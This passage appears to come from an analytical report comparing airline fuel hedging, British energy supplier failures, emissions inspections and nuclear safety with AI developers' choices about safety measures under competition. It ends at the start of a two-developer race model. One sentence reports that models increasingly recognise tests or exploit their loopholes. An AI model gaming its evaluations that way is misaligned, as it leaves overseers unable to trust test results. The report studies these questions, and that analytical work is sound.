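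The order of the exits fits this account, as does Kirby's remark that "no one hedges anymore". But Southwest kept hedging for most of a decade after its three largest rivals had stopped, so the pressure to match them cannot have been very strong. Expensive options and volatile refining margins could also have led each airline to stop hedging independently. Neither Alaska nor Southwest has publicly named competitors as a reason. Most likely, hedging looked like poor value to airlines that expected to raise fares instead. Their rivals' exits probably made that easier, but there is no direct evidence that the earlier exits caused the later ones.

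### How much of the 2026 shock did fares recover?

US and Israeli strikes on Iran raised fuel prices in March 2026. By late October, jet fuel cost about twice as much as before the war. From January to August, US airlines spent $42.9 billion on fuel for scheduled flights, $13.2 billion more than a year earlier, although they used slightly less fuel. KSL's *Delta Air Lines cuts profit outlook as fuel costs outpace fare gains* gives these figures and also reports that in the five months to August, US fares averaged about 25% more than a year earlier.

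Delta's accounts allow the fullest estimate of how much of the extra cost an unhedged airline recovered. The second-quarter figures come from Delta Air Lines (2026), and the third-quarter figures from KSL and from Corry (2026), in *Delta reports strong demand despite higher fares*. The table uses Delta's adjusted results, which exclude its refinery's sales to other companies and some hedging gains and losses. Changes are from the same quarter of 2025.

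| Delta in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel price per gallon | $2.62 | $3.93 | $3.61 |
| Change in fuel cost | +$0.2 billion | +$1.9 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| Change in revenue | +$1.2 billion | +$2.2 billion | +$2.4 billion |
| Change in operating profit | +$0.07 billion | −$0.50 billion | −$0.03 billion |
| Operating margin (a year earlier) | 4.6% (4.5%) | 8.8% (13.3%) | 9.4% (11.1%) |

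In the second quarter, Delta's revenue rose by $2.16 billion, and higher non-fuel costs took up $0.75 billion of that. The remaining $1.41 billion covered 74% of the extra fuel cost. By the same calculation, Delta recovered nearly all of its extra fuel cost in the third quarter. Its margin still fell that quarter because about the same profit was a smaller share of a larger revenue.

These figures probably overstate the effect of higher fares, since some of the revenue growth would have happened anyway and some came from Delta's other businesses, such as repairing aircraft for other airlines. Passenger revenue per seat-mile (one seat flown one mile) is a narrower measure. It rose from 17.86 to 19.83 cents in the second quarter, which brought in about $1.55 billion across all the seats Delta flew, or 81% of the extra fuel cost. But it had already risen by 6% in the first quarter, when the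 war affected only the last month. If it would have risen by another 6% in the second quarter without the war, the rest of the increase covered only 37% of the extra fuel cost.

So the second-quarter recovery was between about 40% and 80%. Skift (2026) reported in July that American had offset half of its higher fuel costs with fares, which is within that range.

Fares also take time to catch up with fuel prices. In July, Delta forecast a third-quarter fuel price of $3.15 a gallon and an operating margin of 11% to 13%. Fuel came in at $3.61, adding more than $500 million to the expected bill. Revenue grew by 16%, close to the forecast, and operating profit fell more than $400 million short of the middle of the forecast range. Delta therefore recovered little of the unexpected increase within the quarter, partly because airlines sell many tickets well in advance. By early October, it had already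 sold almost 60% of the fourth quarter. A hedge would have been most useful after fuel prices rose and before fares caught up.

The airlines also cut back on seats. Delta announced in April that it would reduce its planned growth until fuel got cheaper. By September, American, United and Southwest were dropping their least profitable routes (Osmonbekov, 2026, *American, United and Southwest are all cutting 'marginal routes'*). This resembles the three-firm example, in which unhedged firms respond to higher costs by producing less, which raises the price.

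Delta has some protection that its rivals lack because it bought a refinery near Philadelphia in 2012 with enough capacity to supply nearly three-quarters of its fuel. The refinery earns more when refining margins rise, which offsets the part of the fuel price that Alaska and United found hardest to hedge, but it doesn't protect Delta against the price of crude. Delta expects the refinery to make $700 million in 2026, compared with a $6 billion rise in the airline's fuel bill.

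Southwest's decision looks costly in hindsight. Its fuel bill rose by $821 million in the third quarter. The largest share of its fuel that it had covered for 2025 was 47%. Contracts fixing that share at the previous year's prices would have saved about $390 million in that quarter alone, compared with $148 million in premiums for the whole of 2025. The options Southwest used to buy would have saved less, because an option usually pays out only after prices have risen by some amount, and an option on crude oil would not have covered the rise in refining margins.

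### Europe's hedged airlines

European carriers were much better protected when the war began. Ryanair has hedged about 80% of its fuel for the year to March 2027, and Lufthansa more than 70% for 2026. Air France-KLM also had an active hedging programme at the time. The Straits Times reported that air fares in the European Union rose by 5.8% in the year to September, compared with more than 20% in the United States.

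An airline that has hedged three-quarters of its fuel bears a quarter of a price increase, and European fares rose by roughly a quarter as much as American ones. The match is probably partly luck, since not every airline flying in Europe was that well hedged. An effect of hedging on fares would also be hard to reconcile with the argument that cash-settled hedges should not change them, unless airlines set fares to cover their average costs. The difference may instead have little to do with hedging, because analysts say that American travellers are less sensitive to price than others.

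The next year should help settle this, because many European hedges run out. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, expects European fares to rise 15% to 20%, since no airline there is well hedged until the summer of 2027. If fuel prices stay about the same and fares jump as the hedges expire, that would be good evidence that the hedges were holding fares down.

The shock also hurt hedged airlines. Ryanair and Lufthansa cut flights on some routes to limit the cost of their unhedged fuel. Norwegian Air Shuttle had to reverse some of its fare increases because customers would not pay them. Customers might refuse higher fares because rival airlines have locked in cheap fuel, or because they have less to spend.

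### Why no US airline has gone back

No major US airline had resumed hedging by late October 2026. American, United, Delta, JetBlue and Allegiant had no material fuel hedges, Frontier had no active ones, and Alaska and Hawaiian had closed out their remaining hedges.

This is weak evidence that US airlines are content without protection, because several committed hedgers abroad have also stopped buying protection. Ryanair announced in September that it had stopped hedging. Finnair has hedged 34% of its fuel for 2027 and is adding no more, and its finance chief, Pia Aaltonen-Forsell, pointed out that any new hedge would lock in today's high prices. But some airlines outside the US have expanded their hedging since the war began.

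In theory, a high fuel price is no reason to stop hedging, because a fairly priced contract should break even on average whatever fuel costs today. But managers often treat a hedge as a bet on whether prices will rise. If they buy protection only when it looks cheap and drop it after it loses money, an industry can have very little protection when prices jump, even if no airline is copying another.

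### Which airlines suffered most

The four largest US airlines paid similar prices for fuel in the third quarter of 2026, but their results were very different.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Fuel price per gallon | Change in fuel cost | Revenue | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | $3.61 | +$1.6 billion | $17.6 billion | $756 million |
| United | $3.90 | +$1.8 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
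| American | $3.85 | +$1.9 billion | $16.3 billion | −$269 million |
| Southwest | $3.92 | +$0.8 billion | $8.4 billion | $270 million |

Most of these figures come from Xinhua's *High fuel costs squeeze major U.S. airlines' profits despite strong revenues* (2026), and the figure for Delta's net profit comes from dpa-AFX's *Delta Air Lines Inc Reveals Fall In Q3 Income* (2026). United's revenue rose by about $2.7 billion and Southwest's by about $1.5 billion. Both increases exceeded the airlines' extra fuel costs, though their other costs also rose. *United Posts Record $17.9 Billion Q3 Revenue, Forecasts Over 20% Growth* (2026) reports that United's revenue per seat-mile rose 15.9%.

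American's fuel bill rose by about as much as United's, but American lost money. It depends more on leisure travellers, who are quicker to refuse higher fares, and its many short flights burn more fuel per mile. Fuel could get even more expensive. For the fourth quarter, American expected to pay $4.70 a gallon, United about $4.80 and Southwest about $4.55. Deutsche Bank analysts expected airlines to recover a smaller share of the increase that quarter and not to catch up fully until early 2027.

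Smaller airlines did worse. Alaska paid $4.43 a gallon in the second quarter, while American, Delta and United paid closer to $4, and it had lost nearly $500 million by July. It no longer had its hedging options, though they would not have covered the West Coast refining margins it had complained about. The fuel shock hurt low-cost carriers most, and Spirit, which was already in financial trouble, shut down.

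The airline case supports only part of the claim that competition makes firms give up protection. Healthy companies in a competitive industry did give up expensive protection, and their customers then paid for much of the loss it would have covered. But there is little evidence that they gave it up because of their rivals, and an industry that can pass on its costs may not have needed much protection on average. Some airlines, however, could not raise fares fast enough. Those with weak finances had the most to gain from hedging before the war, but many of them could not have afforded it.

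## British energy suppliers: undercutting hedged rivals while others bear the losses

Unhedged US airlines recovered much of the 2026 rise in fuel costs from their passengers, and shareholders bore most of the rest. British energy suppliers faced a much steeper price rise in 2021, and a price cap limited what they could charge. Twenty-nine of them failed between July 2021 and May 2022. Households across the country paid the costs of these failures, including the customers of suppliers that had hedged.

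### How a losing bet can pay

Shareholders of a limited company can lose the money they put in, but they do not owe its remaining debts. Suppose owners put £2 million into an energy supplier that doesn't hedge. There is an 80% chance that wholesale prices stay low and the supplier gains £10 million, and a 20% chance that prices jump and the supplier loses £60 million. The supplier loses £4 million on average (80% of £10 million minus 20% of £60 million). But if prices jump, the owners lose only their £2 million, and other people bear the remaining £58 million. On average, the owners gain £7.6 million and everyone else loses £11.6 million.

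A hedge that prevented the £60 million loss would save £12 million on average, but only £0.4 million of that would go to the owners. They would need to have £40 million of their own money at stake for the risk to cancel out their expected gain.

The owners can also use the gain from the bet to cut prices. If they gave customers £9 million of the £10 million gain through lower prices, they would still be £0.4 million better off on average. A hedged rival whose owners have more to lose would struggle to match those prices for long.

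### Easy to enter, cheap to leave

British households have been able to choose their gas and electricity supplier since the 1990s, but six large companies had more than 90% of the market until 2015. In 2016 the competition authority estimated that weak competition was costing customers £1.4 billion a year. Ofgem, the energy regulator, wanted new companies to challenge the big six.

Ofgem made it easy for new suppliers to enter the market. Until 2019 it did not examine applicants' finances in detail or require owners to commit their own money, and it never formally refused a licence, according to the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022). Intermediaries could obtain licences and sell or rent them to new suppliers. The number of suppliers rose from 12 in 2010 to 70 in mid-2018.

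Owners also lost little when a supplier failed. Ofgem usually moves a failed supplier's customers to another company, which can recover its extra costs through a levy on all households' bills. After the collapse, Ofgem commissioned the consultancy Oxera's *Review of Ofgem's regulation of the energy supply market* (2022), in which some interviewees described entering this market as a "free bet". A supplier could leave part of its energy unhedged and undercut its rivals while prices stayed low, and its owners would lose little if prices rose and it failed.

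Even when a failed supplier had good hedges, its customers did not necessarily benefit. Suppose it had contracts to buy gas at last year's lower price. Its administrators would sell them to repay creditors, and any money left over would go to shareholders. If a parent company held the contracts, it could keep the gain. The customers' new supplier would have to buy gas at the current price and recover the extra cost through the levy. Owners of a struggling supplier could therefore profit from letting it fail, and Oxera's interviewees cited cases where they believed this had happened.

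Owners had an incentive to gamble, but there is little direct evidence of whether most of them set out to exploit the system. None of the failed companies in Oxera's sample had paid dividends in the years before they failed. Interviewees pointed out that owners can take cash out in other ways, such as payments to affiliated companies, and some owners may have hoped to sell a fast-growing business.

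### What the collapse cost

Wholesale gas prices rose nearly six-fold between February and December 2021. Ofgem moved about 2.4 million customers of 28 failed suppliers to other companies. A court-appointed administrator used public money to run the 29th, Bulb, which had about 1.6 million customers.

The National Audit Office reported that the supplier failures other than Bulb's cost an estimated £2.7 billion, or about £94 per customer. Many customers of failed suppliers also lost cheap fixed deals and paid an average of £30 a month more until those deals would have ended.

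Part of the £2.7 billion only moved costs between households. Oxera examined the first £1.8 billion of claims on the levy and found that £1.7 billion covered the gap between the wholesale price of energy and what the cap let the new suppliers charge. Without the cap, the customers of failed suppliers would have paid more of this themselves. Oxera thought different regulation could have avoided the other £120 million, which included customers' lost credit. The new competition had also lowered some households' bills in earlier years.

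Supporting Bulb cost the government much less than people feared. The support reached an estimated £3.02 billion before repayments from Octopus Energy, which took over Bulb's customers in December 2022. Energy prices then fell, and the government recovered all but about £6 million, according to The Independent's *Octopus Energy to repay £3bn of taxpayer money used for Bulb takeover*.

The government chose to leave most of Bulb's energy unhedged, although Ofgem advised at least a partial hedge. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) reports that this saved an estimated £240.7 million by December 2022. Officials reasoned that the Treasury could cover a bad year, so paying private firms for protection was poor value. This fits the theory that a hedge is worth little to someone who can absorb a loss without further damage, which a supplier with almost no capital cannot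 do.

### Two ways to grow with little capital

Oxera identified two risky business models among fast-growing suppliers, and a company could combine them. In the "timing model", a supplier enters when wholesale prices are low and undercuts rivals that hedged at higher prices.

Suppose a hedged supplier has locked in a year's energy at £500 per household, and the market price then falls to £400. A new supplier that buys energy only as its customers use it can offer a fixed price of £450 and expect to make £50 per household, leaving aside other costs. The hedged supplier would lose £50 per household by matching that price. But if the market price later rises to £900, the new supplier loses £450 per household, while the hedged one still pays £500.

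The pattern of entry broadly fits this model. New suppliers entered the market almost every month from late 2015 to early 2018, stopped when wholesale prices rose in 2018, and returned when prices fell in 2019. Seven suppliers grew more than 15-fold between 2018 and 2021, especially fast after the low prices of early 2020, and at least six of them failed in the crisis. But low energy prices would also attract companies with no plan to gamble, and almost any supplier with little capital would fail after a sharp price rise.

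In the "growth model", a supplier relied on its customers' prepayments for funding. Nearly two-thirds of households paid by direct debit, typically the same amount each month, so they built up credit in summer and used it in winter. Nothing stopped a supplier from spending this credit on running costs. As long as it kept adding customers, new payments could cover old obligations.

Avro, which had about 519,000 customers in 2020, shows how this could work. It lost £28.0 million in the 18 months to June 2019, yet its operations brought in £4.8 million of cash. In 2020 its customers' credit equalled about 80% of its total assets.

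Oxera found more support for the growth model than for the timing model. At Bulb and four other failed suppliers, equity (assets minus debts) fell as customer growth slowed. This is a loose test, because a prepayment adds a debt as well as cash and so does not raise equity. Equity also falls at any company that keeps losing money, whatever its business model. Most of the failed suppliers in Oxera's sample relied on customer credit more than the survivors did, which is better evidence for the growth model.

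A supplier that depends on growth can run out of cash and fail when new customers stop arriving, even if it has hedged. The more suppliers failed for this reason, the less of the collapse was due to missing hedges.

### How much did missing hedges matter?

Ofgem asked suppliers how much of their expected demand they had hedged. The table covers the eight largest suppliers that failed from September 2021 onward and are named in Oxera's hedging data. It shows their first detailed answers, most of which date from April to July 2021.

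| Failed supplier | Customers, July 2020 | Hedged three months ahead | Hedged nine months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avro | 519,000 | 20% | 15% |
| People's Energy | 186,000 | 67% | 0% |
| Pure Planet | 137,000 | 100% | 100% for fixed tariffs, 0% for variable |
| Igloo Energy | 123,000 | 19% of electricity, 40% of gas | 0% |
| Together Energy | 85,000 | 87% | 95% |
| Orbit Energy | 58,000 | 100% | 100% |
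| PFP Energy | 49,000 | 91% | 73% of electricity, 69% of gas |
| Green Supplier | 48,000 | 0% | 0% |

Oxera had answers about hedging from 15 failed suppliers, including some that failed before the main price rise. Seven had no hedges or had hedged less than six months ahead. Three had hedged further ahead but had covered less than half of their demand that far ahead. Four had hedged more than half of their demand for nine months or more. The remaining supplier gave unclear answers.

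Counting customers instead of companies makes missing hedges look more important. Oxera names 12 suppliers in this data that failed from September 2021 onward. The three well-hedged ones (Together, Orbit and PFP) had about 15% of the 12 suppliers' customers, while Avro alone had 41%. Bulb, whose hedges Oxera also considered inadequate, had more customers than all 12 combined. So most of the affected households had suppliers with small or short-term hedges.

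The data have large gaps, however. Only 60% of suppliers disclosed how much they had hedged and for how long. Utility Point refused to answer even after Ofgem made its questions more specific. Some suppliers with small or short-term hedges survived.

Octopus, a rival of the failed suppliers, blamed a lack of hedging for 85% of the cost of the failures, according to Current±'s *Ofgem's approach to licensing allowed market that was vulnerable to large-scale shocks*. But a large wholesale bill does not show that missing hedges caused the failures. A failed supplier's hedges do not transfer with its customers, so the levy has to cover high wholesale prices even when the supplier was fully hedged.

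More of the failed suppliers lacked capital than lacked hedges. Every failed company for which Oxera had 2020 accounts owed more than it owned, including PFP, which was well hedged. But so did Octopus and OVO, two large suppliers that survived. The lack of hedges probably explains much of why the losses were so large, and thin capital helps explain why so many suppliers could not survive them.

### The price cap as a rival explanation

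In 2019 the government introduced a cap on default tariffs, which apply to customers who have not chosen a deal. Ofgem reset the cap every six months using earlier wholesale prices, so it lagged when prices rose. At wholesale prices on 22 December 2021, a year's energy for a typical household cost £2,630, before a supplier's other costs. Even the higher cap that took effect the next April limited the whole bill to £1,971.

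The cap hurt hedged suppliers too. Oxera found that from late 2020, even suppliers that hedged six months ahead were paying more for energy than the cap allowed. The cap also made it harder to know how much to hedge. Together Energy told Ofgem that customers on its capped tariff could leave at any time without a fee, so it had hedged all of their expected demand for the next month but only 20% for the sixth month. If prices fell, customers might leave and the supplier would have to sell surplus energy at a loss. If prices rose, the capped tariff would become the best deal, and the supplier might have to buy extra energy at high prices.

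The National Audit Office judged that many suppliers would probably have failed even without the cap because their finances were so weak. This is persuasive for suppliers that had sold fixed-price deals without hedging, since they could not have raised those prices even without the cap. The cap is a more convincing explanation for the failure of a well-hedged supplier such as Together.

A supplier that cannot raise its prices should have more reason to hedge than an airline that can. Many suppliers still hedged little, as one would expect if their owners had little to lose.

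Competition seems to have reduced hedging mainly by moving customers to suppliers that hedged less. There is no sign that hedged suppliers gave up hedging to compete. Most of the surviving suppliers that Oxera studied had hedged a large part of their demand well in advance.

### US banks that sold their hedges

American banks had a similar incentive in 2022, when interest rates rose quickly. A bank that owns a bond paying 2% loses money when new bonds pay 5%, because buyers won't pay full price for the old one. It can hedge with an interest-rate swap, in which it pays a fixed rate and receives one that rises with market rates.

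*Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than three-quarters of reporting banks made no material use of swaps to hedge, in data covering almost 95% of US bank assets. Banks' assets lost $2.2 trillion in value, and hedges offset little of the loss, one of the researchers wrote in ProMarket.

As interest rates rose, the banks with the most fragile funding sold or reduced their hedges. They relied heavily on uninsured funding, such as deposits above the insurance limit, which customers tend to withdraw quickly when a bank seems to be in trouble. Economists call this kind of risk-taking "gambling for resurrection". It resembles a nearly bankrupt firm's gamble at its lenders' expense, except that depositors and the federal deposit insurer would bear much of the loss.

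Failing airlines dropped their hedges because they were short of collateral, but that is a less likely cause here because these swaps gained value as rates rose. A bank could, however, record a profit by selling such a swap, so some managers may have wanted to improve their accounts more than to gamble. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) later combined this research with work on how banks classify bonds to keep losses out of their reported results.

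In a model by Varraso (2025), banks with little net worth take less interest-rate risk, despite deposit insurance, because failure would cost them their future profits. The owners in the energy example would likewise refuse the bet if failure also cost them more than £38 million in future profits, because a 20% chance of that loss would outweigh their average gain of £7.6 million.

British energy suppliers had much less to lose. The six large companies' average pre-tax margin fell from about 4% in 2016 to below zero in 2019, and many of their challengers were losing money too. The price cap and competition both contributed to this. Competition can make a company's owners more willing to gamble, whether or not their rivals are hedged, because it reduces the profits they can expect if the company survives.

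## What AI safety measures cost and who benefits from them

An airline that drops its fuel hedge mostly puts its own profits at risk. But when British energy suppliers failed, households that had never been their customers paid higher bills. AI safety measures range between these two cases. A developer under competitive pressure has good reason to keep a measure that protects its own business, but much less reason to keep one that mainly protects people outside the company.

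### What each measure costs

| Safety measure | Main cost | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Delay | Customers, if the tests find everyday faults; outsiders, if they find dangerous capabilities |
| Filters against misuse | Computing power and wrongly refused requests | Mostly outsiders |
| Security against theft of a model | Money and slower research | The developer, and outsiders whom a thief could harm |
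| Withholding a model or restricting access to it | Lost sales | Mostly outsiders |
| Safety research | Staff and computing power | The developer, its customers, outsiders, and rivals who use the findings |

The cost of a delay depends on what rivals do. Suppose a new model will earn a developer an extra $300 million a month until a rival overtakes it in four months. If the developer spends one of those months on testing, it loses $300 million. But if the rival also spends an extra month on testing, the lead still lasts four months and the developer earns the same amount a month later. Testing is therefore cheaper for a developer whose rivals test too, which gives it an incentive to match them.

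Test results can lead to further costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also reports that reliable testing has become harder because models more often recognize a test or exploit loopholes in it. Developers may now have to spend more time on testing to get the same assurance.

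A misuse filter blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Running it takes computing power, but its mistakes may cost more. Suppose a service gets 100 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the others would block 9,500 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones. That is more than 50 harmless requests refused for each harmful one blocked, and any customer who is wrongly refused could try a rival's model instead.

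Security benefits the developer more. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. But the developer's own interest justifies only some of the security that outsiders would want. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and cost other people $9 billion through cyberattacks. A measure that cuts the chance of theft by two percentage points is worth $20 million to the developer and $200 million to everyone together. If the measure costs $50 million, whether in direct spending or delayed research, a developer that considers only profit will skip it.

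Restricting access to a model directly reduces its developer's sales. Anthropic has let only selected organizations use its powerful Mythos model. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes how the company extended access in June 2026 to about 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also said that many other developers might have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without such safeguards. If they do, the restriction will protect outsiders for only about 6 to 12 months, unless the selected organizations use that time to strengthen their defences.

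Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If all of that went to making models more capable instead, and progress were proportional to computing power, a six-month project would finish about 11 days sooner. The estimate covers one week at one developer. It leaves out salaries and presumably the filters that run on customers' requests.

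Cash probably does not limit this spending. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, had committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, and would need still more. Computing power may therefore play the role that aircraft played for airlines short of collateral, because a developer cannot use the same chips for safety research and for training its next model. Investors may also prefer that the computing power go to the next model. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

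Some safety research pays for itself. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, much as hedging helped American life insurers win customers. Work on preventing a rare catastrophe is harder to sell, because each customer would get only a tiny share of the benefit and could not tell whether the work had succeeded.

### Where the comparison with hedging breaks down

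A hedge only moves a loss to a bank that agreed to take it, so if every airline stops hedging, the losses fall on different people. A safety measure, like the factory's sprinklers, can reduce the total harm. If every AI developer drops an effective one, total harm rises, and some of it falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

A hedge also has a market price and a visible result, so Southwest knew what its options cost and how much they had saved it. A developer has much less information about its safety measures. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without an accident is then 90% with the measure and 82% without it, so managers would learn very little from ten accident-free years about whether the money was well spent.

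An airline that regrets dropping its hedge can buy a new one, though at current prices. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter later or withdraw the model. But if it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, it cannot get the copies back. A mistake about security or publishing a model is therefore more serious than a similar mistake about a filter on a hosted service.

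Finally, a hedged airline may gain passengers when an unhedged rival fails, but a serious AI accident could hurt every developer if customers lost trust in the technology or governments restricted it. Each developer would then benefit from its rivals' safety measures, but when choosing its own measures it would ignore the damage an accident could do to its rivals. One developer's filter also protects outsiders less if a rival leaves its own model unfiltered, because someone planning an attack needs only one capable model without a filter.

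Because of these differences, evidence from industries where cutting corners harms other people may be a better guide to AI than evidence from hedging.

### When customers want leniency

New York requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass, while other people breathe most of the exhaust. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. Losing a customer can also mean losing repair work worth far more than the test.

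The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. For each added rival, that amounts to passing roughly one more of every hundred cars that should fail.

The effect is small, but the details point to cheating. Pass rates did not rise with nearby competition at facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles. At garages open to the public, competition affected pass rates for cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on those for newer cars. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. In British energy, too, the companies that took the risks were often new.

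*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile. The government there decides how many firms can inspect vehicles in each local market, and it added firms in 13 markets between 2013 and 2024. The study covered more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a rival entered, the chance of passing at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the failure rate fell by about half.

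Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the rival opened, perhaps because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes before customers had a choice. Air pollution rose by about 20% after the rival opened. Some of that increase may have come from heavier traffic, since the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing.

The largest change came when a firm with no competitors gained one. This could explain the small effect in New York, where many garages already had rivals. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, they also found almost no effect. In their model of a market with two firms, each has an incentive to match the other, so either both are honest or both are lenient. With more firms, this incentive weakens and can reverse.

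Competition also made Chilean firms more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment, but the researchers found no increase in accidents. Accidents have many causes, so a small increase would be hard to detect. They also suggest that drivers learn about a fault even when the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers want working brakes for their own safety, but have little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust. Similarly, a business will complain if an AI model deletes its files, but may never find out that the model helped a stranger plan an attack.

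### When an accident costs the operator money

Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. Many US states deregulated their electricity markets from the late 1990s, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, according to Davis and Wolfram (2012). The regulated utilities had charged prices based on their costs, but the new owners sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these owners would cut spending on safety.

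*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at reactors that were sold and at those that stayed under price regulation. Fires, unplanned changes in power, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, so their owners did not improve safety by running them less.

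A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of profit every day it stands idle. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance to avoid shutdowns, and that the better maintenance also made the reactors safer. A regulated utility that could recover its costs through its prices had less to lose from a shutdown.

The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods and found much smaller effects. The effect on unplanned power changes was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied. But even Lei and Tsai's results don't suggest that competition made the reactors more dangerous.

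Neither study could measure the risk of a catastrophe, the risk that matters most to outsiders. Hausman assumes that it rises and falls with the risk of smaller incidents, but the owner's incentives differ for the two. A fire that stops a reactor for a month costs the owner a month's profit. A meltdown could do far more damage than the owner could pay for, and limited liability leaves others to bear the rest. Hausman also notes that the argument depends on a strict regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and that it may not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

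### Misconduct and carbon emissions

Studies that cover many industries give mixed results. Chen, Su and colleagues, in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, studied 8,427 US firms from 2000 to 2018. They measured competition by how closely changes in rivals' product descriptions matched a firm's description of its own products. Firms in the third of the sample that faced the most competition had a recorded violation in 7.4% of years, compared with 17% for those in the third that faced the least. Large firms commit more violations, but the relationship held after the researchers controlled for size.

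They also looked at 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which expose American firms to more foreign competition. Penalties at the affected firms fell by about 18.6% relative to other firms. The researchers are cautious about calling this cause and effect, and their main database includes only violations that the authorities caught.

They argue that customers and employees can more easily leave a firm that misbehaves if it has many competitors. In support of this, share prices fell further in the most competitive markets after violations that hurt customers or workers. Share prices did not react significantly to environmental violations, which mostly hurt people who are neither. Yet firms in competitive markets also committed fewer environmental violations, and their sales grew more slowly after such violations. So some customers seem to punish firms for harming other people, at least once the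 harm becomes public.

Carbon emissions harm people all over the world, and the two studies of competition and emissions contradict each other. *The Carbon Cost of Competitive Pressure* (Pursiainen, Sun and Xiang, 2025) covered 3,725 US firms from 2002 to 2023 and used the same measure of competition as Chen and colleagues. An increase of one standard deviation in competition was associated with 4% to 5% more direct emissions per dollar of revenue. The link was stronger for firms based in areas where people cared less about corporate action on climate change.

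In *How Does Competition Affect Firms' Carbon Performance?*, Nerlinger, Kathan and colleagues (2025) instead used cuts in US import tariffs to study the effect of competition, and found that emissions per dollar of revenue fell. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, they reported falls of 20% to 25% for direct emissions and 10% to 15% for emissions from purchased energy.

Part of the disagreement could come from dividing emissions by revenue. If competition forces a firm to cut its prices by 5% and it produces as much as before, its emissions per dollar of revenue rise by about 5% even though its factories are no dirtier. Pursiainen and colleagues control for profit margins and sales growth, but this may not remove the effect entirely. The effect cannot explain why emissions per dollar fell after the tariff cuts, however, since cheaper imports should also push prices down.

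Pursiainen and colleagues also used exchange-rate changes that made imports cheaper, and still found higher emissions per dollar. So the idea that foreign competition makes factories more efficient while other competition doesn't is not enough to explain the conflict, which remains unresolved. Carbon is also an imperfect test of how firms treat outsiders, because burning less fuel saves the firm money.

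### Which AI safety measures are most exposed to competition

Competition did the clearest damage in vehicle inspections, where customers wanted less protection, other people bore the harm, and cheating was hard to catch. It did no visible damage in nuclear power, where an incident stopped the owner from earning money and a regulator could close the plant. The misconduct results fit this contrast fairly well, since competition let customers and workers punish firms whose violations came to light.

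Misuse filters are most like emissions tests, because they refuse customers' requests in order to protect other people. But the owner of a polluting car gains from falsely passing the test, whereas most people who use AI don't want to do harm and only dislike having ordinary requests refused. A more accurate filter would satisfy them without protecting others any less, so a developer could respond to competition by improving its filter instead of weakening it. Restricting a whole model doesn't allow for this kind of improvement, because it turns away harmless customers along with dangerous ones.

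Tests for everyday faults are closer to maintenance at a nuclear plant, because a model that often fails will lose customers, and will lose them faster if they have good alternatives. Developers lack this commercial incentive to test for rare, catastrophic misuse, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether they did those tests well. The nuclear owners also answered to a regulator that could shut their reactors. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management in AI, by contrast, is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

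## Models of AI developers choosing between speed and safety

Researchers could measure how competition affected vehicle inspections and nuclear plants because governments kept records of tests and incidents. For AI developers, most of the argument rests on mathematical models. These models are either pure theory or calculations from assumed numbers, and none is estimated from developers' actual safety choices. They are still useful for finding which assumptions lead developers to cut safety and which lead them to keep it.

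### Two developers, two possible games

Suppose two equally good developers are racing to build a very powerful AI model, and each must decide whether to keep a slow safety measure or cut it. The winner's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the winner kept the measure and a 20% chance if it didn't. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a developer that cuts the measure while its rival keeps it wins 70% of the time. Winning without a disaster is worth 100 to a developer, and a disaster leaves both with 0.

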